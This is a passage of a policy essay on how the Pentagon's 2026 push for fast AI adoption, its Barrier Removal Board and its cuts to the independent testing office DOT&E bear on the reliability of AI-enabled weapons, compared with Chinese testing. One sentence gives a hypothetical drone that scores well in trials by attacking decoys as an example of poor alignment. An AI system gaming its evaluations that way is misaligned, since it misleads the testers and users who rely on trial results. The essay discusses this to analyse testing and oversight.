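The Pentagon's developmental testers chiefly advise against treating a test as a single event. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides for the testers' office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) recommend starting the process at the beginning of a system's life and taking measurements early. This is close to the life-cycle testing that Chinese researchers have proposed. In September 2025 the office published a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. American advice on testing was therefore still getting more detailed while the Pentagon was dismissing people who checked the results.

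### Testing as a barrier

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. For example, a drone that scores well in trials by attacking decoys would be badly aligned.

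*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly the main projects deploy AI and report the results every month. It also says new contracts should let the military install the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly to remove "blockers", and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the board should look for them.

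Three days later, Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that barriers in areas including "test and evaluation" were now operational risks, and added that "we are blowing up these barriers". Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that a "SWAT team" would have authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

The strategy's list of blockers ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees testing requirements themselves as part of the problem. The wording leaves some room for a kinder interpretation, since a barrier *to* testing might be a crowded test range or a contractor who won't share data, and removing it would mean more testing.

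Because the board can waive only non-statutory requirements, its power over each check depends on where the check comes from.

| Check | Basis | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | Pentagon policy | On paper, yes, but the law of war would still apply |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy | On paper, yes |
| Procedures in Manual 5000.101 | Pentagon policy | On paper, yes, except where they repeat a statute |
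| Independent oversight of operational tests for major programmes | Statute | No |
| Advice in the 2025 guidebooks | Guidance | There is nothing to waive |

So the board could set aside most of the rules written specifically for autonomous weapons and AI, but that doesn't show that it has.

The 30-day target also leaves about as little time for testing as the PLA's rush to buy DeepSeek did. Much of the American strategy is about office software, including a website that gives about three million people access to commercial models, and a quick rollout there is reasonable. But the Swarm Forge project, in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI, is subject to the same monthly reports on speed.

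Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. Reliability isn't part of the definition, though he may have taken it for granted.

### Fewer testers

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent check on operational testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The military services run most tests, and DOT&E judges whether the tests are adequate and reports to Congress.

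Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the office in May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cited its figures in a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August:

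- DOT&E's authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30.
- Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173.
- It oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding.
- It lost its contractor support, and with it about two months' access to a central store of test data.

By these figures, DOT&E went from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. The ratio is crude, since it leaves out military staff and counts administrators, but the real loss was larger because the contractors left too. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in areas they didn't know well. They thought this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

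The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. GAO reported a higher risk but no weapon failures caused by the cuts, and the staff who described the risk had just lost most of their colleagues. The oversight list also shrank for several reasons. Still, it's hard to see how 30 people could examine AI-enabled weapons as closely as 126 did, especially when AI needs new tests after every substantial update.

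The fast track is probably the bigger worry for AI. GAO said the services might be using it and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Software and cheap drones are well suited to the fast track, so the programmes most likely to contain new AI may be the ones DOT&E is least likely to review.

By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Warren and Norcross objected to the removal in the same letter, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the dispute. The removal weakens NSCAI's argument from American openness.

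### New orders and an overdue directive

American policy has moved in more than one direction. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. But one of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", which requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also orders officials to plan for an AI test range and prepare standard methods for testing AI.

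Its definition of robustness is demanding because a robust system must maintain a level of performance even outside its intended operating conditions. Testing a ship detector to this standard would mean exposing it to jamming and decoys that its designers hadn't planned for.

The memorandum also repeats the American assumption that competitors have used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it offers no evidence and doesn't name China.

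Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a deadline of 3 September. Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 version as the current rule on 23 September, and no replacement seems to have appeared publicly since. The new version could be stricter or looser. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover any software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drones that carry out the attack. That would bring many more AI systems under review.

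Congress may make the review harder to avoid. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If enacted in this form, it would stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving the review. The committee also wants DOT&E to ensure the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

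The Pentagon has been reorganizing to field drones faster. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The command's mission is to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth has also issued guidance to shorten approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

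### Can users find the faults?

Defenders of the faster approach can agree that reliability matters and still argue that soldiers who use a system will find its faults sooner than testers who study it for years, and that quick updates will then fix them.

Their best example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. CSIS describes how volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. It grew one application at a time as units asked for help with problems such as telling friendly drones from hostile ones. CSIS concludes that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants American forces to experiment with autonomy in exercises now. It also wants systematic evaluation of how the software behaves and where it fails, so it isn't arguing for less testing.

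CSIS is inconsistent about how urgent the matter is. It says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

GAO also supports part of the defenders' case. In December 2025 it recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated short cycles and get continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with another five. According to Warren and Norcross, it had addressed none of them by August.

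Quick updates improve a system only if they remove faults faster than they add them. Suppose a drone's software has 40 faults, and each update fixes a quarter of those that remain. If each update also introduces two new faults, about nine are left after 12 updates. If each introduces ten, there are still 40. An army that updates every week needs tests to know which case it is in. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to a model's data or training can significantly change its behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

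Users also report only the faults they notice. An operator will complain about a drone that crashes, but may never learn that a detector failed to display an enemy ship. Soldiers on exercise can't report how the software handles a decoy that the enemy is saving for a war. Ukraine gets useful feedback because its soldiers face a capable enemy every day. American forces have recent combat experience, so they should gain more from the fast approach than the PLA would, though less than Ukraine does.

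Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon's January strategy judges success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This is a little overstated, since the strategy also calls for continuous field experiments. But the monthly reports on deployment speed give a programme manager a reason to call a disappointing trial a success, much like a Chinese officer whose chairman has asked for progress.

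Wood and Hamilton think cutting red tape can't make machine learning quick to test, because checking one version of a model can take longer than building the next. As a compromise, they would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to review systems during development. This would catch some faults while they are still cheap to fix. But companies would be free to ignore the advice, so someone independent would still have to decide whether the weapon is ready.

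### How the comparison could reverse

Suppose the United States required 300 trials without a failure before it fielded a certain drone, and China required 100. The American trials would rule out a failure rate above about 1%, and the Chinese trials one above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Now suppose an American board cuts the requirement to 60 to save time. The American trials would then rule out only a failure rate above about 5%. China would have the stricter standard, without having run a single extra trial. (These requirements are invented, and neither country publishes such a number for its drones.)

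The United States probably still applies the heavier standard to major programmes such as a new missile or aircraft. The law requires independent oversight of their operational tests, and Congress and GAO can find out when that oversight weakens. For fast-track drones and commercial AI models, the American lead may already be small or gone. American officials who assume that China will field such systems with lighter assurance are relying on a view of the Pentagon that is several years out of date.

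Evidence of American decline is also much easier to find. GAO can count the posts at DOT&E and interview the remaining staff, but nobody publishes a similar review of the PLA's testers. If both countries cut their testing by half, outside observers would probably hear only about the American cuts. The American cuts therefore don't show that the gap has narrowed unless Chinese testing has stayed at least as heavy as it was.

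Chinese reactions have focused more on control than on testing. In March 2026, for example, Jiang Bin warned about algorithms and the power of life and death. A commentary from Fudan University, a civilian institution, discusses the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and argues that Trump's June memorandum is mainly about redefining the government's relationship with leading AI companies. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would allow "any lawful use" of its models, including in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal court blocked the designation.

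The American changes could raise or lower Chinese standards. A PLA officer could now cite Hegseth's strategy as proof that the Americans are hurrying and China has no time for long trials. A Chinese tester could answer that an enemy who fields poorly tested weapons is giving China faults to exploit, and that the PLA should not make the same mistake. In 2024 the tester could also have cited the Pentagon's new manual as the standard to match. The manual still exists, but that argument is harder to make when Hegseth is promising to remove the barriers.
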